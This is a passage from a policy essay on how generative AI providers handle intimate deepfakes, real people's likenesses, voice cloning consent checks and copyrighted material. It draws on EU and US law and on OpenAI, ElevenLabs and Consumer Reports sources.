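This settles what kind of measures a company needs but not how well they have to work. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital allows a sufficient reduction, and neither gives a number. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles. In OpenAI's published test of ChatGPT Images 2.5, about 0.5% of hostile sexual prompts produced an unsafe picture. A regulator might consider that reliable, or might object that a million such prompts would produce about 5,000 unsafe pictures at that rate.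 Köver notes that people can get around the blocks at OpenAI and Google too.

Still, a fixed percentage would probably be worse. Test results depend on the prompts, so companies would argue about which prompts to use, and a number that was strict in 2026 could be far too lenient two years later. For now, the practical course for a provider is to keep as evidence the results of tests with consenting volunteers, a comparison with competitors' safeguards, and records of how fast it fixed each reported failure. Grok in early January 2026 would clearly have failed by that standard, at least for pictures that exposed intimate parts.

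### The US Take It Down Act

American federal law regulates the publication of intimate fakes rather than the AI systems that make them. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether real photographs or "digital forgeries." An image counts as a digital forgery if a reasonable person couldn't tell it from an authentic picture.

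For images of adults, prosecutors must also show that the publication was intended to cause harm or did cause it, and that the picture isn't a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. The act also makes it a crime to threaten to publish such an image, but not to make a fake without sharing it.

The other half of the law applies to platforms that mainly host user posts. Since May 19, 2026, they have had to offer a way to request removal. A valid request must identify the image, include a signature and contact details, and state in good faith that the person shown did not consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies, a task well suited to hash matching.

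The 48-hour limit helps victims, because an image can spread through a school in an afternoon. It also encourages platforms to remove too much, because they risk a penalty for leaving up an unlawful picture but are protected from liability if they remove a lawful one in good faith. The act doesn't require them to offer an appeal to the person who posted the picture. Someone could use a false request to remove an embarrassing but genuine news photo.

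X hosts user posts, so the duty covers fakes that Grok publishes there. It probably doesn't cover a stand-alone image generator without a public gallery. A company that runs one has to look to other laws and its own policy for its duties when an image is created.

Enforcement began with the act's criminal provisions. In April 2026, an Ohio man who had made and shared sexual fakes of women he knew pleaded guilty, which prosecutors described as the first conviction under the act. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty and can treat a failure to comply as an unfair or deceptive practice. States cannot enforce that duty, and Virginia and Oregon based their lawsuits on their own consumer protection laws.

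### Four cases

The table shows how both laws apply to four requests a provider might receive. In all four cases, everyone shown is an adult and no real person has consented.

| Request | EU prohibition | Take It Down Act, if published | Usual provider rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic nude of an invented woman | Not covered | Not covered | Often banned as adult content |
| Nude cartoon of a politician | Not covered | Not covered | Often banned; some allow satire |
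| Sexual recording in a real person's cloned voice | Covered | Not covered: visual images only | Banned |
| Erotic story about a real person | Almost certainly not covered | Not covered | Usually banned as harassment |

A sexual image of an invented woman is a simple case only if she isn't based on a real person. A user can describe an ex-girlfriend's face, hair and tattoos closely enough for friends to recognize her without typing a name or uploading a photo. The result would show an identifiable person, and filters that check for names or uploads would not detect it.

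In the politician example, the outcome depends on the style of the picture. If the user changes "cartoon" to "photograph," the EU ban applies, and it has no general exception for satire. A caption reading "AI parody" probably wouldn't help, because realism depends on how the body looks. In the US, a defendant could still argue that the picture was a matter of public concern. A provider that wants to allow political caricature can permit obviously drawn bodies and refuse photographic ones. Image classifiers can distinguish the two fairly well.

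The two laws differ most on cloned voices. The EU text explicitly covers audio, and its recitals count a credible voice as realistic even if it doesn't exactly match the original. The ban still requires the person to appear "engaged in" sexual activity. Moans and first-person speech during sex would meet that test, but it's less clear whether a cloned voice calmly narrating an erotic novel would. Without waiting for a court to decide, a provider can refuse any sexual script in a real person's voice unless that person has agreed to both the clone and the script.

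The story is outside both laws because it contains no image or sound of anyone. It can still humiliate its subject, particularly if the user sends it to her or presents it as true, and then the law on harassment or defamation may apply. Such stories are hard for a text filter to catch because the same name can belong to a private person, a film star or a character in the user's novel. A workable rule is to refuse explicit scenes about anyone identified in the conversation as real. This blocks some fan fiction about celebrities but still allows biographers to report that an affair took place.

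## Deciding when a real person's face may be shown

Most pictures of real people aren't sexual, but a provider still has to decide which of them its model may make. Suppose a user asks for an advertisement in which a famous actor recommends a toothpaste. If the model writes it as text, the actor's main protections are defamation law, which covers false statements of fact that damage a reputation, and privacy law, which can protect even true facts, such as a diagnosis. Neither helps him much, because saying that he likes a toothpaste doesn't damage his reputation or reveal anything private.

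A realistic picture of the actor holding the tube gives people reason to believe he posed for it, which is false even if the picture is flattering. OpenAI's likeness rule covers this case because it bars using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity."

Under that wording, a picture is acceptable if the person agreed to it or if nobody would mistake it for a record of a real event. The user's intention doesn't matter, which makes the rule easier to apply because software can rarely tell what a user intends. But the word "could" doesn't specify who would have to be confused. In March 2023 many people mistook a Midjourney picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket for a photograph, although its maker had shared it with a group for AI art.

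The setting matters here because it can make clear that a picture is fake. A photorealistic picture of a fully dressed minister riding a dragon, for example, would confuse almost nobody. Under the European Union's ban on intimate fakes, a credible face or body is enough, whatever the setting.

Text can raise the same problem when it imitates a document, such as a forged letter or a fake screenshot of a private message. Providers mostly handle these cases under their rules on fraud and impersonation.

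### Four possible rules

The strictest option is to block all real people. The provider refuses prompts that name a person and rejects uploaded photos that contain a face, which is fairly easy because the software doesn't need to identify the face. The policy also blocks a woman who wants to repair a torn photo of her grandmother. Users can get around it by describing someone without naming them, as in "the American president with the beard and the stovepipe hat".

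Blocking a list of names inconveniences fewer people. The software compares each prompt with the list, so it misses misspellings and descriptions. It may also refuse a request for a picture of a plumber who shares a film star's name, and it does nothing when a user uploads a photo and types no name.

Face matching can close that last gap. The software converts each face into a set of numbers and compares it with stored numbers for the people on the list. The provider then has to hold biometric data about everyone it protects, and a long list produces false matches. Suppose that the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons and that the list has 10,000 faces. The chance that a picture of an unlisted person matches at least one of them is:

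1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

A service that handled a million portraits a day would wrongly refuse about 10,000 of them.

Another option is to allow public figures' faces to be shown unless they opt out. The filters are the same, but the people depicted choose whether to be on the list. A film star has an agent to handle this, but a town councillor may not know the list exists and would have to find and contact every company that keeps one, possibly after a fake has already spread. The provider also has to check that each request comes from the person it names.

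The last option, requiring consent from everyone, gives private people the most protection, at least in theory. The simplest way to enforce it is an attestation, in which the user declares that the person agreed, but users can easily lie. A provider can instead ask the person to record a short video, which is harder to fake but puts off honest users. Either way, the rule excludes most satire, because few politicians would consent to it.

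| Request | Block all real people | Block listed names | Allow unless opted out | Require consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographic parody of a prime minister | Refused | Refused if listed | Made unless the prime minister has opted out | Refused in practice |
| Uploaded photo of a colleague, edited into a pirate | Refused | Made | Made unless the colleague has opted out and the software recognizes the face | Made if the colleague agrees, or if the user lies and nobody checks |
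| The user's own portrait | Refused | Made | Made | Made |
| A film star who died in 1960 | Refused | Refused if listed | Made unless the heirs can opt out and do | Depends on whether heirs can consent |

A provider can combine these rules by requiring consent for faces that users upload and allowing public figures whom the model can draw from a prompt alone. The provider then doesn't have to decide who is famous, because a model can rarely draw a private person from a name. This works badly for a satirist who uploads a news photo of a politician, so the provider would need an exception.

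### OpenAI's change in March 2025

OpenAI built its earlier image generator, DALL-E 3, to decline requests that named public figures. When the company added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025, it began allowing many of these requests. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behavior at OpenAI, explained the decision in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, describing a shift from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to narrower limits meant to prevent real-world harm.

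Part of her case was that OpenAI wanted its rules to apply equally to everyone and didn't want to decide who was "important enough" to be protected. So OpenAI created an opt-out list for anyone its models can depict.

She also argued that companies give too little weight to what is lost when a model refuses. They can easily imagine a harmful picture, but they never see the jokes and illustrations that people would have made under a looser rule. Refusals can also offend people. The model had declined requests to make a person in a picture heavier or to make their eyes look more Asian, which implied that there was something wrong with looking that way. Jang credited some of the change to more precise technical controls and said that OpenAI kept stronger protections for minors.

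Her point about hidden downsides is good and applies to most kinds of overblocking. It is less persuasive for likeness, because the person who enjoys the picture usually isn't the person shown in it. The opt-out list also works best for well-known people. If a user uploads a photo of a school caretaker without giving a name, a list of names can't help, and OpenAI would need to match the caretaker's face. OpenAI's service terms require consent, which partly addresses this problem, but the caretaker still has to rely on the user's honesty.

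### Sora and the move to consent

Six months later, OpenAI chose almost the opposite default for video. It released Sora 2, which generates video with matching sound, on September 30, 2025, alongside a social app for sharing the results. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the launch version blocked videos of real people unless they had opted in through a feature called cameo, which let users add their own likeness and control its use. It didn't generate videos of public figures from text prompts. OpenAI also restricted all video uploads and uploads of photos showing realistic people.

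The card gives test results for sexual content, violence, self-harm, extremism and political persuasion. It gives none for showing a real person without consent, so outsiders can't tell how often the block on such content failed.

By the following spring, OpenAI had loosened its rule on photos. dig.watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* summarizes a note OpenAI published on March 23, 2026. Users could now upload photos of other people after attesting that those people had agreed and that they themselves had the right to use the photo. Videos made this way went through stricter checks than videos made with "characters," as OpenAI now called its likeness feature, and always carried a watermark when shared. Pictures of children and people who looked young faced stricter moderation still.

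People with a character could decide who could use it, withdraw that permission at any time, and delete videos in which it appeared. OpenAI also limited large changes to their appearance and tried to prevent embarrassing uses.

The policy used the same word for two very different kinds of consent. The person shown in a character gives permission and can take it back. When a user uploads a photo of someone else, the user says that the person agreed, and that person may never hear about it. Stricter checks on the content of videos made from these photos make sense, but they can't establish whether the user told the truth. Even a character's owner can't withdraw a video that someone has already downloaded.

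OpenAI initially let users make videos of historical figures, although dead people could not opt in. In October 2025 Zelda Williams, the daughter of the comedian Robin Williams, publicly asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father. Later that month OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate objected to disrespectful ones, and said that representatives of other recently deceased public figures could ask it to block videos of those figures too.

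Under that rule, a dead person's face could be shown unless the estate objected, whereas a living person had to consent first. This is a reasonable compromise for a grieving daughter, but the rule's term "recently" is vague, and an estate can object to an accurate historical scene as easily as to a cruel joke. A fixed number of years after death would be cruder but easier to apply.

On March 24, 2026, one day after publishing the note on safeguards, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) mentioned the alarm the app had caused in Hollywood. But Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributed the decision to a shortage of computing power and a narrower focus, so the closure is poor evidence about whether the consent rules worked. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the app and website ended on April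 26, with developers' access set to end on September 24.

### Satire and elections

A ban on realistic pictures of politicians without their consent would prevent many election fakes. It would also block a photorealistic parody of a president asleep at his desk, which is usually lawful in the United States. OpenAI's likeness rule allows satire that nobody could mistake for a photograph, but the company's separate ban on political campaigning may still apply if a candidate's staff request the picture.

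OpenAI's tests of Sora 2 give some idea of how often filters make mistakes here. The filters blocked about 95.5% of the videos that broke the rules on political persuasion and wrongly blocked about 1.3% of the acceptable ones. The error rate could be much higher for satire, because good satire often resembles what it mocks.

The objection that broad rules suppress lawful speech comes up most often in debates about legislation. In *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil-liberties group, Mullin (2026) raises it against a US bill on realistic digital copies of people. Senator Ted Cruz raised similar concerns when he blocked the bill in September 2026. He asked whether it could apply to the AI videos that President Trump shares or the work of satirical sites such as The Onion, according to Raw Story's *Ted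 Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

California passed a law in 2024 against deceptive AI content about elections. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement imitating Kamala Harris's voice, sued, and a federal judge struck the law down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment.

The First Amendment restricts governments, so a company is free to refuse all political satire. But a few companies supply most of the popular image tools, and if they all refuse, many people lose a cheap way to mock the powerful. However, a convincing fake that appears the night before a vote may mislead voters before anyone can correct it.

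It is probably better to prohibit depictions of invented events that a voter could believe than to prohibit showing politicians' faces. This rule would exclude a realistic video of a candidate withdrawing from the race but allow a picture of the same candidate arm-wrestling a lobster. Plausible parody is a harder case. A provider could require a visible label inside the picture, since cropping it out is more difficult than deleting a caption.

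### What provenance marking can do

Provenance marking is meant to help people tell that AI made or changed a file. One method is the C2PA standard, from an industry coalition of the same name. The generator attaches a cryptographically signed record of how it made the file, so that software can detect later tampering. But the record is easily lost, because screenshots don't copy it and many websites delete such data from uploaded pictures.

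Google's SynthID puts the signal in the content itself. In a picture, it makes tiny changes to the pixels that a detector can recognize but people can't see. The mark therefore survives a screenshot, and usually moderate cropping or compression, though heavy editing can remove it. It only helps people who have the right detector and think to use it.

OpenAI attached C2PA records to every Sora video, put a visible moving watermark on many of them, and kept internal search tools for tracing images and audio back to Sora.

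Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect that it is artificial. The marking must be as effective, robust and reliable as is technically feasible. The duty doesn't cover tools that only assist with standard editing or that don't substantially change what the user supplied. It took effect in August 2026, although lawmakers gave systems already on the market a few more months. Article 50(4) requires people who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes, with a lighter duty for obviously satirical or artistic work.

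Marking AI-made pictures helps with the authenticity part of OpenAI's rule, although a missing mark doesn't prove that a picture is real, because some models don't add one. Marking doesn't address the consent part. A mark on the toothpaste advertisement would show that AI made the picture, but the company would still be using the actor's face without his agreement. If the picture were humiliating, people could know it was fake and still share it.

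Searching for a person's likeness can be more useful to that person than searching for a mark. YouTube has a tool that searches for videos using the likeness of creators who have signed up. Macdonald (2026) reports in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* that the company added voice matching in September 2026 to make the results more accurate. This kind of search can find a fake whichever model produced it, but only on YouTube and only for people who have enrolled.

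### Laws on digital replicas

A digital replica is a realistic, computer-generated version of an identifiable person's face or voice. The United States has no general federal law on replicas. The main proposal is the NO FAKES Act, the bill that Mullin and Cruz criticized. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 18, 2026. Cruz voted for it in committee, but on September 30 he objected when Blackburn, its sponsor, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block.

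The bill would give everyone a property right in replicas of their own face and voice. It mainly targets people who publish a replica knowing it is unauthorized, and products designed or marketed for copying specific people. A general image generator would mostly fall outside it, so the bill wouldn't settle which faces a provider should let its model draw.

It has exceptions for news, commentary, satire and parody. It also exempts documentaries and biographical works, unless they give the false impression that the person took part. This condition is close to OpenAI's test of authenticity.

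The exceptions may protect a satirist in court without keeping the satire online. A platform would avoid liability by removing a replica promptly after a complaint. If the satirist contests the complaint, the platform may restore the material, but no sooner than 14 days later, so a joke removed a week before an election would stay offline until after the vote. The bill as introduced would impose damages of at least $25,000 for a knowingly false complaint, which should discourage some abuse. It would also prevent publishers from using an AI label as a defense.

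The right would last for ten years after a person dies. Heirs could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years in total, if they showed that the likeness was still in authorized public use. A film or recording on sale would count, so the heirs of a performer such as Robin Williams could easily renew the right, but most families could not.

Several states already have their own laws. The table compares two of them with the federal bill and with a proposal in Denmark.

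| Law | Status | What it covers | Satire |
|---|---|---|---|
| NO FAKES Act, US | Bill, blocked in the Senate on September 30, 2026 | Face and voice, living or dead | Exempt |
| ELVIS Act, Tennessee | In force since July 2024 | Name, face and voice | Exempt where the First Amendment protects it |
| AB 1836, California | In force since January 2025 | Face and voice of dead celebrities | Exempt |
| Danish bill | Introduced October 8, 2026 | Appearance and voice | Exempt unless it is seriously dangerous misinformation |

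The Danish bill would ban sharing lifelike digital imitations of someone's appearance or voice without their consent, and it still needed parliament's approval when the government introduced it (The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026)). Someone turned a picture of the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, into a video without her consent. She wants technology companies to remove illegal deepfakes quickly and hoped the law would take effect at the new year (B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026)).

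The Danish bill's treatment of satire is its most unusual part. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that parody and political criticism would remain legal unless they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers others. A fake video of a health minister telling people to drink bleach might lose its protection even if its maker meant it as a joke. This limit is narrower than a ban on realistic depictions of politicians, and a provider could reasonably copy it.

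All four laws treat face and voice together. A provider can also cover both with one definition of likeness in its written policy, even though its software has to check pictures and recordings differently.

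## Checking consent before a voice is copied

Policies for voice products are mostly about whose voice the model copies, because the words of a harmful recording are often harmless. *Statement of Justin Brookman* (Brookman, 2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee from the product-testing nonprofit Consumer Reports, quotes several of the group's members about scam calls. One woman in New York heard "Hi Gramma, this is Mac," and was then told that he had broken his nose in an accident. She realized the caller wasn't her grandson because he calls her Gramma Beth, but she said the voice sounded exactly like his. Another member went to the bank for $5,000 and refused to believe the teller who said it was a scam. Nobody established how the callers produced these voices, and some may have been good mimics.

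A request for a bank transfer can also seem ordinary if it appears to come from the boss. In a 2019 case that Brookman cites, the managing director of a British energy company wired $240,000 to Hungary because he thought his boss had asked him to. Before New Hampshire's 2024 primary, a robocall in a clone of President Biden's voice urged Democrats to save their votes for November. The advice would have been odd from an unknown caller, but Biden's voice made it sound like an instruction from the leader of their party.

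### How software compares two voices

A cloning service uses a neural network to reduce a recording to a voice profile, often a few hundred numbers that reflect features such as pitch and timbre. The speech model then uses the profile to read a script in a similar voice. Speechify, a text-to-speech company, accepts recordings of 5 to 60 seconds.

Profiles can also show whether two recordings are likely to come from the same person. In fact, Google researchers built an early cloning system in 2018 around a network that they had trained to verify speakers. A common way to compare two profiles, a and b, is cosine similarity:

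similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The similarity score is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. For example, with only two numbers per voice, the profiles (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) score 0.96, while (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) score 0. The provider chooses a threshold and treats any higher score as a match. A cold or a cheap microphone can lower the score even when both recordings are of the same person, and two brothers may score higher than two strangers.

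### ElevenLabs' safeguards

ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026), which the company last updated on October 5, describes several overlapping protections.

ElevenLabs screens every sample that a user uploads for cloning against a list of protected voices called No Go Voices. The list is meant to cover public officials, candidates, celebrities and other well-known people, and in 2025 it covered hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update. Such a list could stop another clone of Biden's voice, but it leaves out nearly everyone else. Brookman describes a Maryland case in which a high school's athletic director reportedly faked a recording of his principal making racist remarks, after the two had discussed the director's poor performance.

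Voice CAPTCHA protects people who aren't famous. The user has to read a newly generated script aloud, and the software compares that live recording with the uploaded sample. If the software checks the words as well as the voice, someone who has only an old voicemail from the target should fail, because the voicemail doesn't contain the script.

A live reading is a weaker check against someone who can already convert their own voice into the target's. An April 2026 letter to ElevenLabs, published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), cites September 2025 research that found real-time cloning tools were accessible even to people with limited technical skill. A live reading also shows only that the speaker took part. A narrator who reads the script to make a clone for one audiobook hasn't agreed to the clone's use in a casino advertisement.

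ElevenLabs also moderates content automatically and can block some of it before the model generates audio, which may catch a crude scam script. Consumer Reports recommends going further and adding "semantic guardrails" that block phrases common in fraud. But scammers can reword their scripts, and crime writers need many of the same phrases.

The other protections mostly help after someone has made a recording. ElevenLabs says its systems are designed to trace audio to the account that made it, and it can suspend users who break its rules. It has offered a free tool for recognizing its own audio since 2023, and it recently began adding Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark. Such methods can help investigators, as when the security company Pindrop identified ElevenLabs' software as the source of the fake Biden call. But someone who answers a scam call has no file to upload to a detector, and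 tracing the account may reveal only a throwaway email address.

People can also report to ElevenLabs that someone has used their voice without consent, but they first have to find out that a clone exists. The victim of a scam call is usually not the person whose voice the scammer copied.

Of these measures, only the live reading gives an ordinary person much protection before a clone is made. ElevenLabs doesn't say in its description whether it requires the reading for every kind of clone.

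### Choosing a threshold for the live reading

A speaker check can make two kinds of mistake. The false-accept rate is the share of impostors it accepts, and the false-reject rate is the share of genuine speakers it rejects.

Suppose a service receives 100,000 cloning requests a month, 98,000 from people copying their own voices and 2,000 from people trying to copy someone else's. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

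| Threshold | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Impostors accepted | Genuine speakers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 0.5% | 100 | 490 |
| Medium | 1% | 2% | 20 | 1,960 |
| High | 0.1% | 8% | 2 | 7,840 |

Raising the threshold from medium to high stops 18 more impostors but turns away 5,880 more genuine speakers. Most of those speakers could try again in a quieter room, so the harm to them may be small. Accepting an impostor can lead to somebody losing their savings, which is a reason to set a fairly high threshold.

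Retries also help impostors. At the medium threshold, an impostor who makes ten independent attempts has a roughly 10% chance (1 − 0.99^10) of getting through at least once. The service therefore has to limit attempts, and it should count them by target voice as well as by account, because an impostor can open new accounts.

The false-accept rate is usually measured on people speaking in their own voices. An impostor using a good real-time clone might score nearly as high as the target, so raising the threshold wouldn't help much. The service would need a separate detector for synthetic or replayed speech, which would also make mistakes.

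### What outside testers found

Consumer Reports published a test of six voice-cloning services in March 2025. Its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice on each service using publicly available audio. They succeeded easily on ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, which only required users to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to copy the voice.

Resemble AI required a live recording, but the researchers got around that by playing existing audio from a computer, according to NBC Miami. Descript required the speaker to record a specific consent statement, which was the most effective check of the six. Someone could still fake that statement with a clone from another service. A service with weak checks can therefore make another service's check less effective, although a scammer who already has a usable clone may not bother to make a second one.

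Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the study had a small sample and relied on information the companies reported about themselves, and that some didn't respond. These limits matter little for the main finding, since a single successful attempt shows that a checkbox is the only barrier. But a few attempts can't establish how often Descript's check would fail.

ElevenLabs said at the time that it already used Voice CAPTCHA and No Go Voices. Both may have worked as intended without affecting the test if the service didn't require a live reading for the researchers' clone and the employee wasn't on the protected list. A company that advertises a consent check should say which products use it.

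The 2025 results may no longer describe these products. Speechify, for example, seems to have added a script for users to read. But Consumer Federation of America's *Speechify's Unfair and Deceptive Practices* (2026) alleges that users can make a clone without reading the script, or by playing a recording out loud. It also alleges that one person can clone dozens of voices without the company intervening. The document summarizes a complaint that the consumer group prepared with law students at UCLA and addressed to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general. These allegations come from an advocacy group, not a controlled test, but a tester could easily check the claim about the script by uploading a willing colleague's voice and reading the wrong words.

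Many services also knew little about their users. In the 2025 test, Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked for only a name, an email address or both. Consumer Reports recommends collecting credit card details too, so that investigators can trace fraudulent audio to a person. A thief can use a stolen card, but the requirement still makes it slower to open many accounts.

### Assistants that use preset voices

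A company can avoid most of these problems by not letting users supply a voice. ChatGPT's voice feature offers nine voices, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes the model behind it as designed "for conversation, not voice impersonation." OpenAI can get consent from a few voice actors before release, and its software then only has to check whether the model is still speaking in the selected voice.

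OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that, in internal tests, the classifier that checked whether GPT-4o was keeping to its preset voice caught every deviation OpenAI considered meaningful. Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so about 4% to 5% of its flags were wrong.

A wrong flag could end the conversation, and OpenAI acknowledged that this happened more often than necessary in languages other than English. A larger share of flags was probably wrong in everyday use than in the tests, because the model rarely changed its voice by accident.

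OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-Live reports that testers tried to make the model clone voices and impersonate people with the surrounding safeguards switched off, and that the model complied with policy by default. This is encouraging because it suggests that the product doesn't depend entirely on a classifier. But the card gives no failure rate for these tests and no figure for accidental changes of voice, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-Live does better than GPT-4o did.

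Preset voices can cause problems too. In May 2024 OpenAI withdrew a preset voice called Sky after the actress Scarlett Johansson complained that it sounded like her. OpenAI said that another actress had recorded it. A check for deviations from the approved voices would not catch such a resemblance, because Sky was itself an approved voice. A scammer who pretends to be from a bank's fraud department doesn't need any particular voice, so the provider still has to check the words spoken.

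According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), developers who want a custom voice must contact the sales team about eligibility. Reviewing each customer by hand is slow, but it is practical when there are far fewer of these customers than ChatGPT users.

### How often clones fool people, and what fraud costs

Participants in the experiment by Barrington and colleagues usually took a clone for the real speaker. They also correctly identified AI-generated voices as synthetic only about 60% of the time. They knew that some of the voices might be fake, which a frightened parent may not consider. But they heard short clips of strangers, while a parent knows how a child talks and can ask questions.

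People reported losing $3.5 billion to impersonation scams in 2025, about three times as much as in 2020, according to FTC figures cited by the Consumer Federation of America. The total excludes unreported losses and covers every kind of impersonation, including emails from fake banks and texts from fake delivery companies. The figures don't show how much of the money scammers obtained with cloned voices, or whether cloning caused the increase.

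In Britain, 28% of adults believe that a voice-cloning scam has targeted them, according to research cited in The News International's *Hollywood stars back UK campaign against AI voice cloning* (2026). If people can't reliably recognize clones, some of that 28% must have mistaken a human caller for software, and other people won't have noticed a clone. The figure is better evidence of how worried people are than of how often these scams happen.

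There is good evidence that voice clones are convincing and that criminals use them, but no sound estimate of the total losses. A provider can justify a consent check without one, and could learn more by counting how many accounts it closes for impersonation and how many of those had passed the check.

### Robocalls and a right in one's voice

The US rule on AI voices in robocalls concerns the consent of the person called, not the person whose voice is copied. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice." In February 2024, shortly after the fake Biden call, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that this phrase includes AI-generated voices.

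Companies can still make calls that use a copied voice under the ruling, which news reports often called a ban, but they generally need the consent of the person they are calling. A dentist who clones her own voice for appointment reminders, for example, still needs her patients' consent to the calls. The ruling doesn't require the consent of the person whose voice the caller has copied, so a provider's policy has to cover the speaker and the recipient separately.

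The ruling has also been less secure since June 2025, when the Supreme Court held that federal trial courts don't have to accept the FCC's reading of the act in private lawsuits. The FCC fined the political consultant behind the Biden call $6 million under rules against faking caller ID. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the criminal charges.

In August 2026, a group in Britain called Save Our Voices sent an open letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham and launched a petition to give people a statutory right to their own voice. More than 80 performers support the campaign, including Hugh Bonneville and Nicola Coughlan. British law has no such general right, so an actor with a complaint has to rely on other law, such as false endorsement or data protection.

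A statutory right would help most when the copier is a company that the speaker can find and sue. If a publisher cloned an audiobook narrator's voice, she could sue without having to show that listeners thought she had endorsed the book. The right would help much less against an anonymous caller abroad who is already committing fraud. Its effect would also depend on details such as whether it covers impressionists and how long it lasts after the speaker's death.

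### People who have lost their speech

Some of the people with the best reasons to clone a voice can't pass a consent check that requires them to read aloud live. Motor neurone disease, throat cancer and strokes can take away a person's speech, and a clone made from old recordings lets that person type words and hear them in their own voice. In 2024 doctors in Rhode Island used an OpenAI model to recreate the voice of a young woman who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumor, using a recording from a video she had made for a school project.

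Some of these users can't pass a consent check, either because they can't read a script aloud or because illness has changed their speech so much that it no longer matches the old recording. A list of protected voices can also stop users from copying their own voices. Jennifer Wexton, a US congresswoman with a degenerative brain disease, addressed the House of Representatives in July 2024 using an AI version of her earlier voice, which ElevenLabs had made. A strict block on politicians' voices would have prevented this.

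A separate process with human reviewers makes more sense than lowering the threshold for everyone, which would let in more impostors and still exclude anyone who can't speak. The user could confirm the request on video with a typing device or an eye tracker, and a speech therapist could vouch for them. The provider could then tie the clone to a single account. Someone might forge a therapist's letter, but they would have to deceive a reviewer for each voice they wanted to steal.

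The extra work would probably be manageable. If 200 of the 98,000 genuine users in the earlier example needed this process and each case took half an hour, the reviews would take 100 hours a month, less than one full-time job. The delay could still be hard on someone whose speech is failing quickly. Providers can shorten it by letting people record their voices and pass the live check soon after a diagnosis, and by storing the verified profile until they need it.

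## Handling copyrighted text, characters and music

Copying a song, like cloning a voice, requires permission, but the permission must come from the song's owner, and the harm is mostly financial. If a model prints the full lyrics of "Forever Young" for a user who wants to sing it at a school reunion, the user means well and nobody is in danger, but the songwriters and their publisher lose a licence fee. The same output would be fine if they had sold the provider a licence.

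Unlike most other categories in a content-safety policy, copyright depends on permission. No permission makes child sexual abuse material acceptable, and a permit wouldn't make it safe to hand out instructions for making a nerve agent. Copyright owners often want companies to use their work and pay for it, so this category has produced licensing deals as well as lawsuits.

Software can measure how closely an output resembles a known work, but that doesn't settle whether the output infringes copyright. The output alone doesn't show whether the copyright has expired, whether anyone involved has a licence, or whether a legal exception applies. US courts, for example, decide whether a copy is fair use by weighing its purpose, the nature of the original, the amount copied and the effect on the original's market. Four lines of a song may be lawful in a review but infringing on a T-shirt, and the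 user may not choose how to use them until weeks after the model generates them.

Developers also copy works, often by the million, when they train a model. An output filter can't undo that copying. It deals only with what the finished model produces, and each case can be different. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* predicts that owners who sue over outputs will have to litigate each alleged infringement separately. Providers also have to judge outputs individually, but in a second or two and millions of times a day.

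OpenAI's usage policy bans "attempts to infringe on intellectual property rights of others" in the same entry as malicious hacking. The word "attempts" fits a user who sets out to copy something, but it fits less well when a user only half remembers a song and the model recites it. A court may hold the provider responsible for that recitation.

### What copyright covers in each medium

Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. For example, anyone can write about an orphan who goes to a school for wizards, but they can't copy J. K. Rowling's sentences.

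| Material | What copyright covers | What anyone may use |
|---|---|---|
| Prose or poetry | The wording, and sometimes a detailed plot | Facts, themes, stock phrases |
| Drawn character | A distinctive look and set of traits | The general type, such as a hero in a cape |
| Song as written | Melody and lyrics, and any original harmony or arrangement | Genre, tempo, common chord sequences |
| Recording | That particular captured performance | In the US, a new recording that imitates it |

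In a 2015 case about replicas of the Batmobile, a US appeals court held that copyright protects a character only if it has physical as well as conceptual qualities, is recognizable as the same character wherever it appears, and is especially distinctive. Darth Vader easily meets this test, but a nameless knight in black armor probably doesn't. An essay can discuss Vader at length without copying anything protected, so a text filter should usually allow a name that an image filter blocks.

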